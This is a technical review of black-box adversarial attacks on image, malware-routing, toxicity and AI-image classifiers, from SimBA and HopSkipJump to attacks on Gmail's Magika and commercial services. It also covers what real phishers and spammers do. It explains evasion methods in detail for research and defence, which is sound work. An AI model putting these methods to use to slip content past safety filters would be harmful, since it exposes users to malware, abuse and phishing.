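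Suppose SimBA attacks the three-feature filter in steps of 0.3 and happens to try feature 2 first. Raising it lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.67, so the attack keeps the change. Next it tries raising feature 1, which increases the score, so it lowers feature 1 instead and the score falls to 0.52. Feature 3 also takes two tries, and the score reaches 0.49. SimBA reaches the same message as the gradient method in six queries instead of seven, counting one for the seed's score.

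SimBA's directions are all at right angles to each other and it never uses one twice, so no step can cancel another. This also means that after $T$ steps of length $\epsilon$, the total change has an L2 norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. For example, 400 steps of length 0.2 give a total change with an L2 norm of at most 4.

In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. In SimBA-DCT, each is a wave pattern across the whole picture, and the attack starts with the coarsest patterns. When Guo and colleagues tested random directions on a ResNet-50 classifier, 98% of the coarse patterns lowered the correct label's score when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single-pixel changes. The coarse patterns reduced the median number of queries for an untargeted error from 944 to 582. However, the attack could not cause an error in a few photographs with coarse patterns,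 so its success rate was slightly lower.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) identified two weaknesses in SimBA. Each step changes the image only a little, and later steps can't undo a poor choice. Square Attack uses the whole L-infinity budget from the first query. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, it changes one random patch at a time and keeps each number in the image exactly $\epsilon$ above or below its original value.

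The attack begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets all the square's pixels to $\epsilon$ above or $\epsilon$ below their original values. It queries the classifier with the result and keeps the new square only if the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score has shrunk. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and on a picture 224 pixels wide they would go from 50 pixels across to 3.

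Squares work well against convolutional networks, whose filters are also square. A square patch contains more complete filter positions than a thin strip of the same area, so it can change the filters' output more. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of each choice on ResNet-50, with changes of up to 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

| Version of the attack | Mean queries | Median queries |
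|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, each with its own sign | 401 | 48 |
| Squares, each pixel with its own sign | 153 | 15 |
| Squares, one sign per colour | 73 | 11 |
| Squares, one sign per colour, no stripes at the start | 91 | 26 |

The stripes alone were often enough to cause a mistake. Against another network, VGG-16, the median successful attack took one query, so at least half the successful attacks ended before the search began. Because the attack never estimates a gradient, gradient masking doesn't hinder it, and it later became useful for testing defences.

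### Starting from a mistake

Small changes to the seed rarely flip its label, so the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and makes it more like the seed while keeping the wrong label. To get a chosen label, the attacker starts from any picture to which the classifier gives that label. Lowd and Meek's spammer had similarly started from a legitimate message and undone changes.

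The attacker first needs to find the boundary, which takes few queries. Suppose the wrong picture is at a distance of 10 from the seed. The attacker can run a binary search along the line between them, like the spammer's search over word counts. Each query halves the interval containing the boundary, so ten queries narrow it from 10 to 10/1,024, just under 0.01.

The attacker now has a picture with the wrong label almost on the boundary, but it may still look nothing like the seed. If the line crosses the boundary at a distance of 8 from the seed, searching further along that line won't bring the picture much closer. The attacker has to move along the boundary to a point nearer the seed.

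The Boundary Attack does this by trial and error. It takes a random step sideways, keeping its distance from the seed, then a small step towards the seed. If the classifier still gives a wrong label, the attack continues from the new position. Otherwise, it goes back. The attack also adjusts its step size. Close up, the boundary looks nearly flat, so about half of all small sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

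Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on ResNet-50 until it stopped improving, which took an average of 1.2 million queries per photograph over 20 photographs. The final changes were about as small as those from two attacks with full access to the model. The median was smaller than for Carlini and Wagner's attack and slightly larger than for DeepFool. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much earlier. In one example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person could see only the cat, but the classifier still called it a Dalmatian.

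### Getting a direction from yes or no

When the Boundary Attack rejects a step, it throws away the answer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those answers to work out which way the boundary faces. Let $\phi$ be +1 if an input gets the wrong label that the attacker wants and −1 if it does not. From a point $\tilde x$ on the boundary, the attacker submits $B$ nearby inputs and computes

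$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(\tilde x + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where the $u_b$ are random directions of length 1 and $\delta$ is a small distance. Directions that lead to the wrong label count positively and the others count negatively, so the average points from the boundary into the region of wrong labels. This works only at the boundary. Further away, nearby inputs all get the same label, and the average says nothing about where the boundary lies.

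Suppose the attacker has reached the boundary of the three-feature filter and makes the same six edits as in the first table, seeing only labels. The filter labels the message legitimate when the attacker lowers feature 1, raises feature 2 or lowers feature 3, and spam when the attacker makes the opposite edits. The average is (−1/3, +1/3, −1/3). All three signs are right, but the average gives the features equal weight, while the filter gives feature 1 four times the weight of feature 3. The estimated direction is 28 degrees away from the true one. Queries that change several features at once help correct this. For example, the filter still labels the message legitimate when features 1 and 2 are lowered by the same amount, so feature 1 must have more weight than feature 2.

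In each round, HopSkipJump estimates the direction at its current boundary point, then steps that way into the region of wrong labels, shortening the step if it lands on an input with the correct label. It then returns to the boundary by binary search along the line towards the seed. If the estimate is good, the new boundary point is closer to the seed than the old one. Jianbo Chen and colleagues proved that, on a smooth enough boundary, the expected estimate approaches the right direction as $\delta$ shrinks. They recommend making $\delta$ inversely proportional to the number of input dimensions, since small deviations from flatness matter more in many dimensions.

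*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump succeeded more often than the Boundary Attack and typically made smaller changes. HopSkipJump also did better against several defences on MNIST given the same number of queries.

Another approach uses labels to approximate scores. In the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker adds small random noise to a picture many times and counts how often the wanted label appears. A picture well inside that label's region keeps the label under more of the noise than one near the edge, so the count behaves like a confidence score. The attacker can then estimate the count's gradient by testing random directions. But each count takes many queries. If the attacker used 50 noisy copies per count and 100 counts per gradient, a single step would take 5,000 queries.

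### Comparing the counts

In the table below, "any" marks untargeted attacks and "chosen" marks attacks that needed one chosen label. All figures are for ImageNet except one row for CIFAR-10. The target is ResNet-50 in every row except ZOO's, where it is Inception-v3. Guo and colleagues reported the figures for SimBA and natural evolution strategies. They also reported the lower figure for the Boundary Attack, which they took from another group's tests.

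| Attack | Access | Error | Change to the seed | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Score | Any | L2, average 1.2 | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| Natural evolution strategies | Score | Any | L2, average 8.3 | 85.4% | mean 28,174 |
| SimBA | Score | Any | L2, average 4.0 | 98.6% | mean 1,665, median 944 |
| SimBA | Score | Chosen | L2, in steps of 0.2 | 100% | median 7,038 |
| SimBA, CIFAR-10 | Score | Chosen | L2, average 2.0 | 100% | mean 322, median 297 |
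| Square Attack | Score | Any | L2, at most 5 | 99.3% | mean 616, median 170 |
| Square Attack | Score | Any | L-infinity, at most 0.05 | 100% | mean 73, median 11 |
| Boundary Attack, stopped early | Label-only | Any | L2, average 6.0 | 100% | mean 123,407 |
| Boundary Attack, run to the end | Label-only | Any | L2, smallest found | 100% | mean 1,200,000 |

The Boundary Attack always has a 100% success rate because it starts from an error and then reduces the change. The meaningful measure is how small the change is after a given number of queries. The two Boundary Attack rows differ by a factor of ten mainly because one group stopped much sooner.

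Better methods are part of the reason the number of queries fell from hundreds of thousands, or even millions, to a few dozen. SimBA and the Square Attack take each step without first using queries to measure a gradient accurately. Searching with coarse patterns and squares also makes use of what researchers had learned about image classifiers, so it wastes fewer queries on changes that hardly affect the score.

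But the goal also became easier. ZOO looked for the smallest possible change and kept refining it after the first success, while the Square Attack stops at the first error within its budget. That budget allows much larger changes. Changing each of Inception-v3's 268,203 inputs by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 25.9, more than 20 times ZOO's average of 1.2. When Andriushchenko and colleagues limited the L2 norm to 5, the mean number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 616. Under the looser budget, even a version of their attack that changed scattered pixels, without squares or shared signs, needed only 401 queries. This suggests that much of the difference from ZOO came from the easier goal and from changing many pixels at once, and less from the squares.

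Requiring a chosen label raises the query count further, as the SimBA rows show. The median is also much higher on ImageNet (7,038 queries) than on CIFAR-10 (297), which has far fewer pixels per image and only ten possible labels. Readers therefore need to know the dataset, the type of error and the permitted change to interpret a claim that an attack takes "a few hundred queries".

Even the same attack on the same type of network can produce different figures. Guo's group found that Bandits, another score-based attack, took an average of 5,251 queries on ResNet-50 and succeeded 80.5% of the time. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it took an average of 939 queries and succeeded 93.2% of the time. Both groups measured changes with the L2 norm. The average change in Guo's test was 5, the maximum allowed in the other test, so the size of the change doesn't obviously explain the gap.

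### What the average leaves out

Query counts vary so much between seeds that an attack's mean and median can differ widely. SimBA's successful attacks took a median of 944 queries, but a small number of difficult photographs raised the mean to 1,665. Neither figure shows how many queries the hardest seeds took. When SimBA-DCT had to produce a chosen label, its median was 4,854 queries, but it had still failed on about 2.5% of photographs after 60,000.

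Researchers also usually calculate these averages from successful attacks alone, so an attack can appear efficient by failing on every hard seed. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared two attacks on Inception-v3 with an L2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean on seeds where every attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 64.5% | 651 | 647 |
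| Square Attack | 92.9% | 1,100 | 352 |

On the photographs where SimBA-DCT, Bandits and the Square Attack all succeeded, the Square Attack needed only about half as many queries as SimBA-DCT. SimBA-DCT has a considerably lower mean number of queries, which is the usual measure, but the Square Attack's mean includes many hard photographs on which SimBA-DCT failed.

Failed attempts also use queries. If every failed attempt used all 10,000, SimBA-DCT would spend an average of 0.645 × 651 + 0.355 × 10,000 = 3,970 queries per seed. Dividing by the success rate gives about 6,200 queries for each success. The same calculation for the Square Attack gives about 1,900. This is a fair estimate of how many queries a persistent attacker would need for each success on randomly chosen seeds, although SimBA-DCT's failed runs may have ended before the limit. For an attacker who can switch seeds, the median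 query count, or even the count for the easiest tenth of seeds, is a better guide.

### Label-only attacks in 2026

Newer label-only attacks save queries mainly by using fewer to test each direction. To find which of two directions reaches the boundary sooner, an attacker could locate the boundary along each with a ten-query binary search, which takes 20 queries in total. *ADBA* (2024) instead compares the directions using an approximate boundary position. If the attacker tries both directions at the same distance and only one changes the label, that direction is better, and the comparison has taken two queries. In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, *ADBA* outperformed four leading label-only attacks.

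Chosen labels remain the hardest case. A random direction from the seed may never reach the wanted label, however far the attacker goes, and until one does there is nothing to refine. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, concentrate on finding that first direction. They consider only directions that move every input number by the same amount, up or down. For such a direction $d$, written as a list of +1s and −1s, the distance to the wanted label is

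$$g(d) = \inf\{r > 0 : x_0 + r\,d \text{ gets the wanted label}\}$$

which is the smallest $r$ that produces the label, or infinity if none does. The attack succeeds if it finds a direction with $g(d) \le \epsilon$ before its queries run out.

GuidedRay gets its candidates from pictures that already have the wanted label. For each number in the input, it notes whether the value in that picture is higher or lower than in the seed, and moves the seed's value the same way. Yuan and colleagues tested how often such a direction reached the wanted label at any distance, using 5,000 seeds from each collection:

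| Images and target | Direction from an unrelated picture | Direction from a picture with the wanted label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

On ImageNet the right kind of picture made success about 20 times as likely, but nine out of ten directions still failed. GuidedRay therefore generates many varied candidates and screens each with a single query. Once it finds a direction that works, it reverses blocks of signs and keeps the reversals that shorten the distance. Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay had a higher success rate than five other label-only attacks on all three collections, with limits of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries. It also had the highest success rate at each limit against adversarially trained models.

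Those query limits are far below the 123,407 queries in the Boundary Attack's row, even though forcing a chosen label is harder. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because GuidedRay's results are success rates within a fixed number of queries, while the Boundary Attack's figure is the average number needed to succeed every time. GuidedRay also limits the L-infinity size of the change, while the Boundary Attack minimises its L2 size. GuidedRay requires at least one picture that the target already gives the wanted label. It needs no substitute model, unlike some recent attacks that save queries by using a substitute's gradient or by training a separate model in advance to predict the boundary.

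Other work tries to make the changes harder to see. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from it. The attack searches over that list using the same kind of yes-or-no estimate as HopSkipJump. To keep the fine detail that reconstruction loses, it reconstructs the picture before and after each change to the list, adds the difference to the original photograph, and submits the result.

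Khine and colleagues report that after 5,000 queries, the altered picture has a structural similarity to the original above 0.99 (1 means identical) and a perceptual distance below 0.01 (0 means identical). The attacker needs a trained autoencoder, but it doesn't have to match the target's subject matter. One trained on ImageNet also worked for attacks on photographs of places and faces. These results measure how closely the altered picture resembles the original, whereas GuidedRay's measure how often an attack succeeds within a pixel budget, so they don't show which attack is stronger.

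## Do these attacks work on commercial systems?

Researchers usually test attacks on models they have downloaded or trained themselves. In a commercial product, the model is one part of a larger system, and the operator can change any part without notice. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied one such product, Gmail's malware detection, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They worked for Google and Google DeepMind, attacked the system with the Gmail team's permission, and then helped build a defence.

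### A misrouted attachment

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too long and cost too much. Gmail first checks each file for signs of known malware. If it finds none, one or more classifiers identify the file's type and send it to a specialised scanner, such as the one for PDFs. Nasr and colleagues attacked one of these routing classifiers, a neural network called Magika. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that doesn't specialise in PDFs and may miss the threat.

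Magika's developers had acknowledged that they hadn't designed it to resist adversarial examples. Gmail adopted it because it recognised many important file types more accurately than older tools did.

Google had also published Magika's code and parameters. The researchers suspected that Gmail used the same version, and the way Gmail handled several test files supported this. The parameters were identical, so the researchers had full access to the component. An outside attacker could have downloaded it too, and would not have needed to estimate gradients from queries or rely on an attack transferring from a substitute model.

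Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers tested 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. At first they ignored whether the altered files would still open, and changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of them. In a stricter test on seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript files, they changed only bytes that could vary without breaking the file. Changing 13 bytes gave a 90% success rate, and changing more raised it to 100%.

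Thirteen bytes is a tiny fraction of a file several megabytes long but almost 1% of what Magika reads. Nasr and colleagues count bytes mainly to compare defences, since malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small.

The 90% figure is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that Gmail delivered. The researchers showed delivery with only one malicious PDF, which popular antivirus scanners did not detect. The altered version also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks. It arrived at a second account they controlled and opened in the PDF viewer on an Ubuntu computer. But it had no .pdf extension, and some recipients might hesitate to open such a file.

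Google responded by changing the production classifier. Retraining it and keeping the new parameters secret would not have been enough, because an attack computed on one retrained copy worked on another 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. An attacker could make that rate much higher by training more copies and attacking them together. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15.

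Google's deployed defence scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before they reach the classifier. It uses a single round of AES, an encryption method that normally applies many rounds. The classifier also trains on scrambled bytes, so it can still learn to tell file types apart, but an attacker without the key can't reproduce the classifier's input. In tests, an attacker with 512 substitutes, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. It gives less protection against someone who attacks the defended classifier directly, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough search could still defeat it.

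### Earlier trials

Outside researchers had tested commercial classifiers for years, usually with much less access. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested Perspective, which scores how abusive a comment is. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues) attacked image filters from Clarifai. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which labels photographs. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tried transfer attacks on image services from four companies.

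| Trial | Service | Access used in the attack | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Perspective | Score | 9 phrases | Scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20% |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | Clarifai's "not safe for work" filter | Score | 21 images, about 200 queries each | 95.2% success |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Google Cloud Vision | Scores for up to ten labels | 1 image shown | Chosen label obtained, no success rate given |
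| Mao and colleagues | Google, Amazon, Alibaba, Baidu | None | 36,000 altered images per task | 6–23% average error on objects |

The first three papers mention no response from the operator.

Perspective's website let anyone type a phrase and see its score. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues entered nine insulting phrases that the site offered as examples, then misspelled the insults or broke them up with full stops or spaces. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one phrase's score from 84% to 20%, although any reader would still understand the insult. The researchers deliberately varied their edits instead of searching for the best one, so a more persistent attacker might have achieved lower scores. An edit that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could reuse a list of misspellings much as spammers reused lists of good words.

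The falling scores don't show how often the attacks would succeed, because that depends on the score at which a website flags a comment. Lowering that threshold alone wouldn't solve the problem, since Perspective also gave high scores to harmless phrases. For example, changing "It's stupid and wrong" to "It's not stupid and wrong" lowered the score only from 89% to 83%.

Bhagoji and colleagues estimated Clarifai's gradient for groups of pixels at a time. They succeeded on 20 of the 21 images, taking about a minute per image. They had selected these images, and even with a random sample, 20 successes out of 21 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 76% to nearly 100%. They also attacked a second Clarifai filter with a picture of drugs and a syringe. After 197 queries, the label changed from "drug", with confidence 1.0, to "safe", with confidence 0.67.

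Google Cloud Vision was harder to attack because its scores were not probabilities and Google did not publish the full list of labels. Ilyas and colleagues still got it to label a picture of skiers as "dog". The same method succeeded on 93.6% of images in laboratory tests where the attacker saw only the top label and its score, with a median of 49,624 queries. Those figures may not apply to Google's service, where the researchers allowed each pixel to change by twice as much.

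### Transfer to cloud services

Mao and colleagues' test was much larger. For object recognition, they took 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and altered each one in 180 ways, varying the substitute, its training and the attack algorithm. They then sent the results to all four companies. The table shows averages for attacks computed on ResNet substitutes:

| Service | Correct label missing | Substitute's wrong label present |
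|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

An indiscriminate attacker who submitted these images at random would need, on average, about four tries to cause one error in Google's service and 16 to cause one in Alibaba's. The attack may not have caused all of these errors, because the first column counts every altered image whose correct label was missing, including any that the service would have got wrong without the alteration.

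These averages describe an attacker who chooses a method blindly. The one-step gradient attack caused an error rate about seven percentage points higher than its iterative version did, which fits the laboratory finding that extra steps can overfit the substitute. Other laboratory findings did not carry over to commercial services. No single architecture was the best substitute for every service, and simpler substitutes were not reliably better.

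Mao and colleagues read the second column as evidence against the claim by Liu's group that targeted attacks almost never transfer. But their "target" was whatever wrong label the substitute gave, not one that an attacker needed, and the service could return that label alongside the correct one. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work if it had to produce one particular label and remove the correct one.

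In a second task, the three services that could judge a person's gender from a photograph had average error rates of about 3% to 12%. Mao and colleagues warn readers not to rank the companies by these results. The order changes even within the object figures, where Baidu had the second-highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second.

### Detectors of AI-made images

Several companies sell classifiers that judge whether an image came from an AI generator. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, Sightengine and Hive, with a transfer attack. They computed changes that fooled seven research detectors at once, then submitted the altered images to both services. Of 50 AI-made images, Sightengine recognised 33 before the attack and none after it, while Hive recognised 30 before and 22 after. Both services had correctly labelled all 50 real photographs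 in the test.

Eddoubi and colleagues call these results preliminary because the sample was small. They also chose the 0.5 threshold themselves, and a customer who set a different one would get different accuracy.

A test set attack would have worked on both services. Sightengine missed 17 of the 50 unaltered AI-made images and Hive missed 20, so an attacker submitting such images could have expected to succeed within about three tries. These images may have been harder than usual to detect because they were only 256 pixels wide and had the same compression as real photographs.

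The attack also weakened five research detectors that were not used to design it, though by very different amounts. Eddoubi and colleagues measured the effect with the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI-made image higher than a random real one. With changes of up to 16 on the 0–255 brightness scale, the AUROC fell by 20% to 25% on three detectors and by 63% and 81% on the other two. In 2020, Carlini and Farid used a substitute model to reduce a research detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.22. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that later work found similar weaknesses in newer detectors.

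Researchers have also mounted outside attacks on the classifiers that screen chatbot traffic.

### Why laboratory rates change in products

A service may compress or resize an image before classifying it, which can erase some of the attacker's changes. Eddoubi and colleagues measured this effect on their seven research detectors. Without compression, the attack lowered the AUROC of the three CLIP-based detectors by 87% to 98%. Saving the altered images as moderate-quality JPEGs reduced that drop to between 45% and 67%. On the four convolutional detectors, compression changed the result by less than five percentage points. An attacker who expects compression can account for it when computing the changes, though Eddoubi and colleagues think this would make the attack transfer less well to unfamiliar detectors.

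Commercial services also label images differently from laboratory models. Amazon's service labeled one picture of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). A laboratory test based only on the top label would count this as an error. Mao and colleagues matched each service's labels to the correct answers by hand and ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. Their error rates depend partly on these cut-offs.

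Prices and rate limits rule out some attacks that work in the laboratory. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the 200 queries that Bhagoji and colleagues needed for an image would cost about 50 cents, while an attack that took a million queries would cost about $2,400. An operator can also make each answer less informative. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded their own models' scores to two decimal places, their attacks' success rate fell to at most 28%. However, they did not adapt the attacks to the rounding, and a label-only attack would not need the scores.

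When a product has several checks, the success rate against one of them can be far from the rate against the whole. Take a router like Gmail's and suppose that it misroutes 90% of altered PDFs. If the PDF scanner catches 95% of the malicious files it receives and the wrong scanner catches only 10%, the share that gets through is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.815$$

If a second file-type check sent half of the misrouted files to the right scanner, the router would still fail 90% of the time, but only 45% of files would reach the wrong scanner. With the wrong scanner missing 90% of its files and the right one missing 5%, the share that gets through would fall to 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 43%. The scanners' catch rates are invented. Nasr and colleagues' single delivered PDF is too little evidence to estimate the real ones.

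Extra components can also create weaknesses. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks by a Microsoft Research team on its own organisation's systems, which had millions of users. The team had full access and found that the flaws often lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not fix them. If one model let an invalid input through, the models after it had to process data they were not designed to handle. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded on their first attempt, which suggests that an operator who watches for repeated failures has some chance to intervene.

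### What one test of a changing service can show

Operators update their models, often without announcing it. Mao and colleagues note that Amazon described its image service as continuing to learn from new data. A successful attack therefore proves only that the service was vulnerable on the day of the test. That may be enough for an indiscriminate attacker, but it is much weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed, especially when researchers report results for one picture of skiers or 21 selected images. A failed attack shows even less, because a different method might have worked.

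Such results become dated quickly. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) found that Perspective had improved greatly in three years in response to criticism. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious shortcomings in several categories of abusive language after a further update in 2022. It used a new set of test phrases, so its results don't show whether the misspellings from 2017 still worked.

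Repeating the old test would answer that question, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had fixed the underlying weakness. If "idiiot" now received a high score, the developers might have made the model resistant to misspellings in general, or they might only have added that one to the training data. An outside tester would have to try new misspellings to find out. Nasr and colleagues helped to design Gmail's defence, so they could train hundreds of new substitutes and attack it again, rather than only check that their old files no longer worked.

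## What do real attackers do?

Phishers and spammers, unlike the people who tested commercial products in the last section, don't publish what they find, so the evidence about them comes from security companies' logs, surveys of practitioners and lists of known incidents. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) drew on all three in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and argued that the few recorded attackers mostly guess, "either indiscriminately or by some coarse heuristic". Four of the six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence.

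Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker who wants money will use the cheapest method that works, and computing an adversarial example is rarely the cheapest. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought the expensive part was building a tool that could produce varied attacks with no telltale pattern, rather than the computation. Berlin also asked why a defender should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

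In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, model theft or poisoned training data. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In a talk the following February, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident that involved gradients. But the database contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they also asked a security company for its logs.

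### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The company sells a phishing detector that analyses screenshots of webpages. Several image classifiers do separate jobs, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form, and the system combines their results into a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. Pages with an uncertain score go to human analysts. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The study covered the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often.

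Two of the authors searched these screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after reviewing 4,600 pages. Only about 2% looked like deliberate evasion. The other 4,500 had confused the detector because they were unlike anything in its training data, for example because a company had a new logo. The table shows what the phishers had done on the 100 candidate pages.

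| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated or overlaid forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the image | 3 |

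The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined tactics. Most of the changes are easy to see. Blurring, cropping and stretching interfere with optical character recognition, the software that extracts text from a picture. Phishers have used such tricks for decades. Six pages showed neither the company's name nor its logo.

The study is good evidence that crude changes still cause problems for a modern detector, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better, because the sample includes only pages on which the detector was uncertain. An attacker with a well-optimised method would aim for a confident "legitimate", and a page with that score would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also picked out the 100 candidates by eye, which favours visible changes. They acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of gradients even for these 100 pages, since an educated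 guess and a computed change can look alike.

Phishers would have had trouble searching for a weakness in this detector anyway, because their label-only access to it would have been slow. To learn how it classified a phishing page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether the address appeared on a blocklist.

### What people do when they can see the score

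A contest in 2021 gave attackers much better feedback. Each contestant received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that the pages still looked the same but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors. The detectors returned a phishing probability for every query. Contestants could submit as often as they liked over 42 days, but the ranking took account of how many queries they made.

Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to train substitutes for the detectors, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, they relied instead on their knowledge of webpage code, as did the person who came third.

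The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but they took 42 days, making their last submission on the final day, while the person in third place, working alone, finished on day 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see what their rivals did, so 42 days overstates their work. Even so, Apruzzese and colleagues make a good case that query counts alone, the usual measure in research, are a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes.

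The fourth team's result is the most relevant to an attacker who isn't penalized for each query. The team apparently automated its search and got the same perfect score, probably with little human effort. That might have been the best strategy if the rules hadn't rewarded using fewer queries. The contest shows that experts can manage without much searching when queries count against them, but not that expertise beats automated search in general.

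### Spam on Facebook

Spammers on Facebook get far less feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues, including David Freeman of Meta, who had inside knowledge of Facebook's defences, describe those defences as four layers. The first looks for signs that a script is making the requests. The second checks whether the account or access token is legitimate. The third looks for behaviour that differs from an ordinary user's, such as acting too fast. The fourth is a classifier that examines the content of a post. Most research on evading spam detectors treats this classifier as the whole system.

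A blocked spammer usually doesn't know which layer of the defense was responsible. Facebook may delete the post, ban the account, show a CAPTCHA or wait before acting, and it can respond differently to the same post at different times. The search methods described earlier assume that each response depends only on the input. If a spammer removes a word and the next post gets through, the reason may be the missing word, a different account or a longer pause between posts. A single misleading response would throw off a binary search for the boundary.

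This describes a design and gives no figures on how much spam gets through, but it explains why a spammer might prefer to vary everything at once and keep whatever works.

### Old tricks in email

Email has the longest record of this kind of evasion. Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that identified misspelling as a common real attack on spam filters, and one of the phishing pages above contained the misspelling "Passwrd". Image spam puts its text in a picture, so a filter has to extract the words before it can classify them. The pay-per-view pirate described earlier similarly hinders a copyright detector by cropping the picture.

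Some recent phishing attacks don't alter the message's content. *Best of the Worst*, IRONSCALES's March 2026 review of two weeks of phishing attacks, describes attackers who send through legitimate services such as Amazon SES and Azure, take over real accounts, or register lookalike domains and set up their records correctly. Their messages pass the checks on where they came from and benefit from the good reputation of the service that sent them. None of these tactics requires the attacker to probe a classifier. Nearly every attack in the review involved stealing passwords or other credentials. IRONSCALES sells email protection, so it has an interest in showing that other products miss attacks, but its examples fit the older evidence.

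Outsiders can learn and control even less when they attack a network intrusion detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that an intruder normally can't query the detector, and that changing one of the features it measures tends to change others. The paper considers simple, blind changes to the traffic the most practical attack. It also says that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese's group for this and doesn't add a new search of the records.

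### How much access do outsiders have?

These examples all come from systems that attackers obviously want to beat. To find out how exposed AI systems are more generally, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data. The researchers recruited the unpaid participants between April and July 2023 through social media, professional contacts and online AI communities. About half had models in production, and 13.7% of their companies were in cybersecurity. Each person answered about one project.

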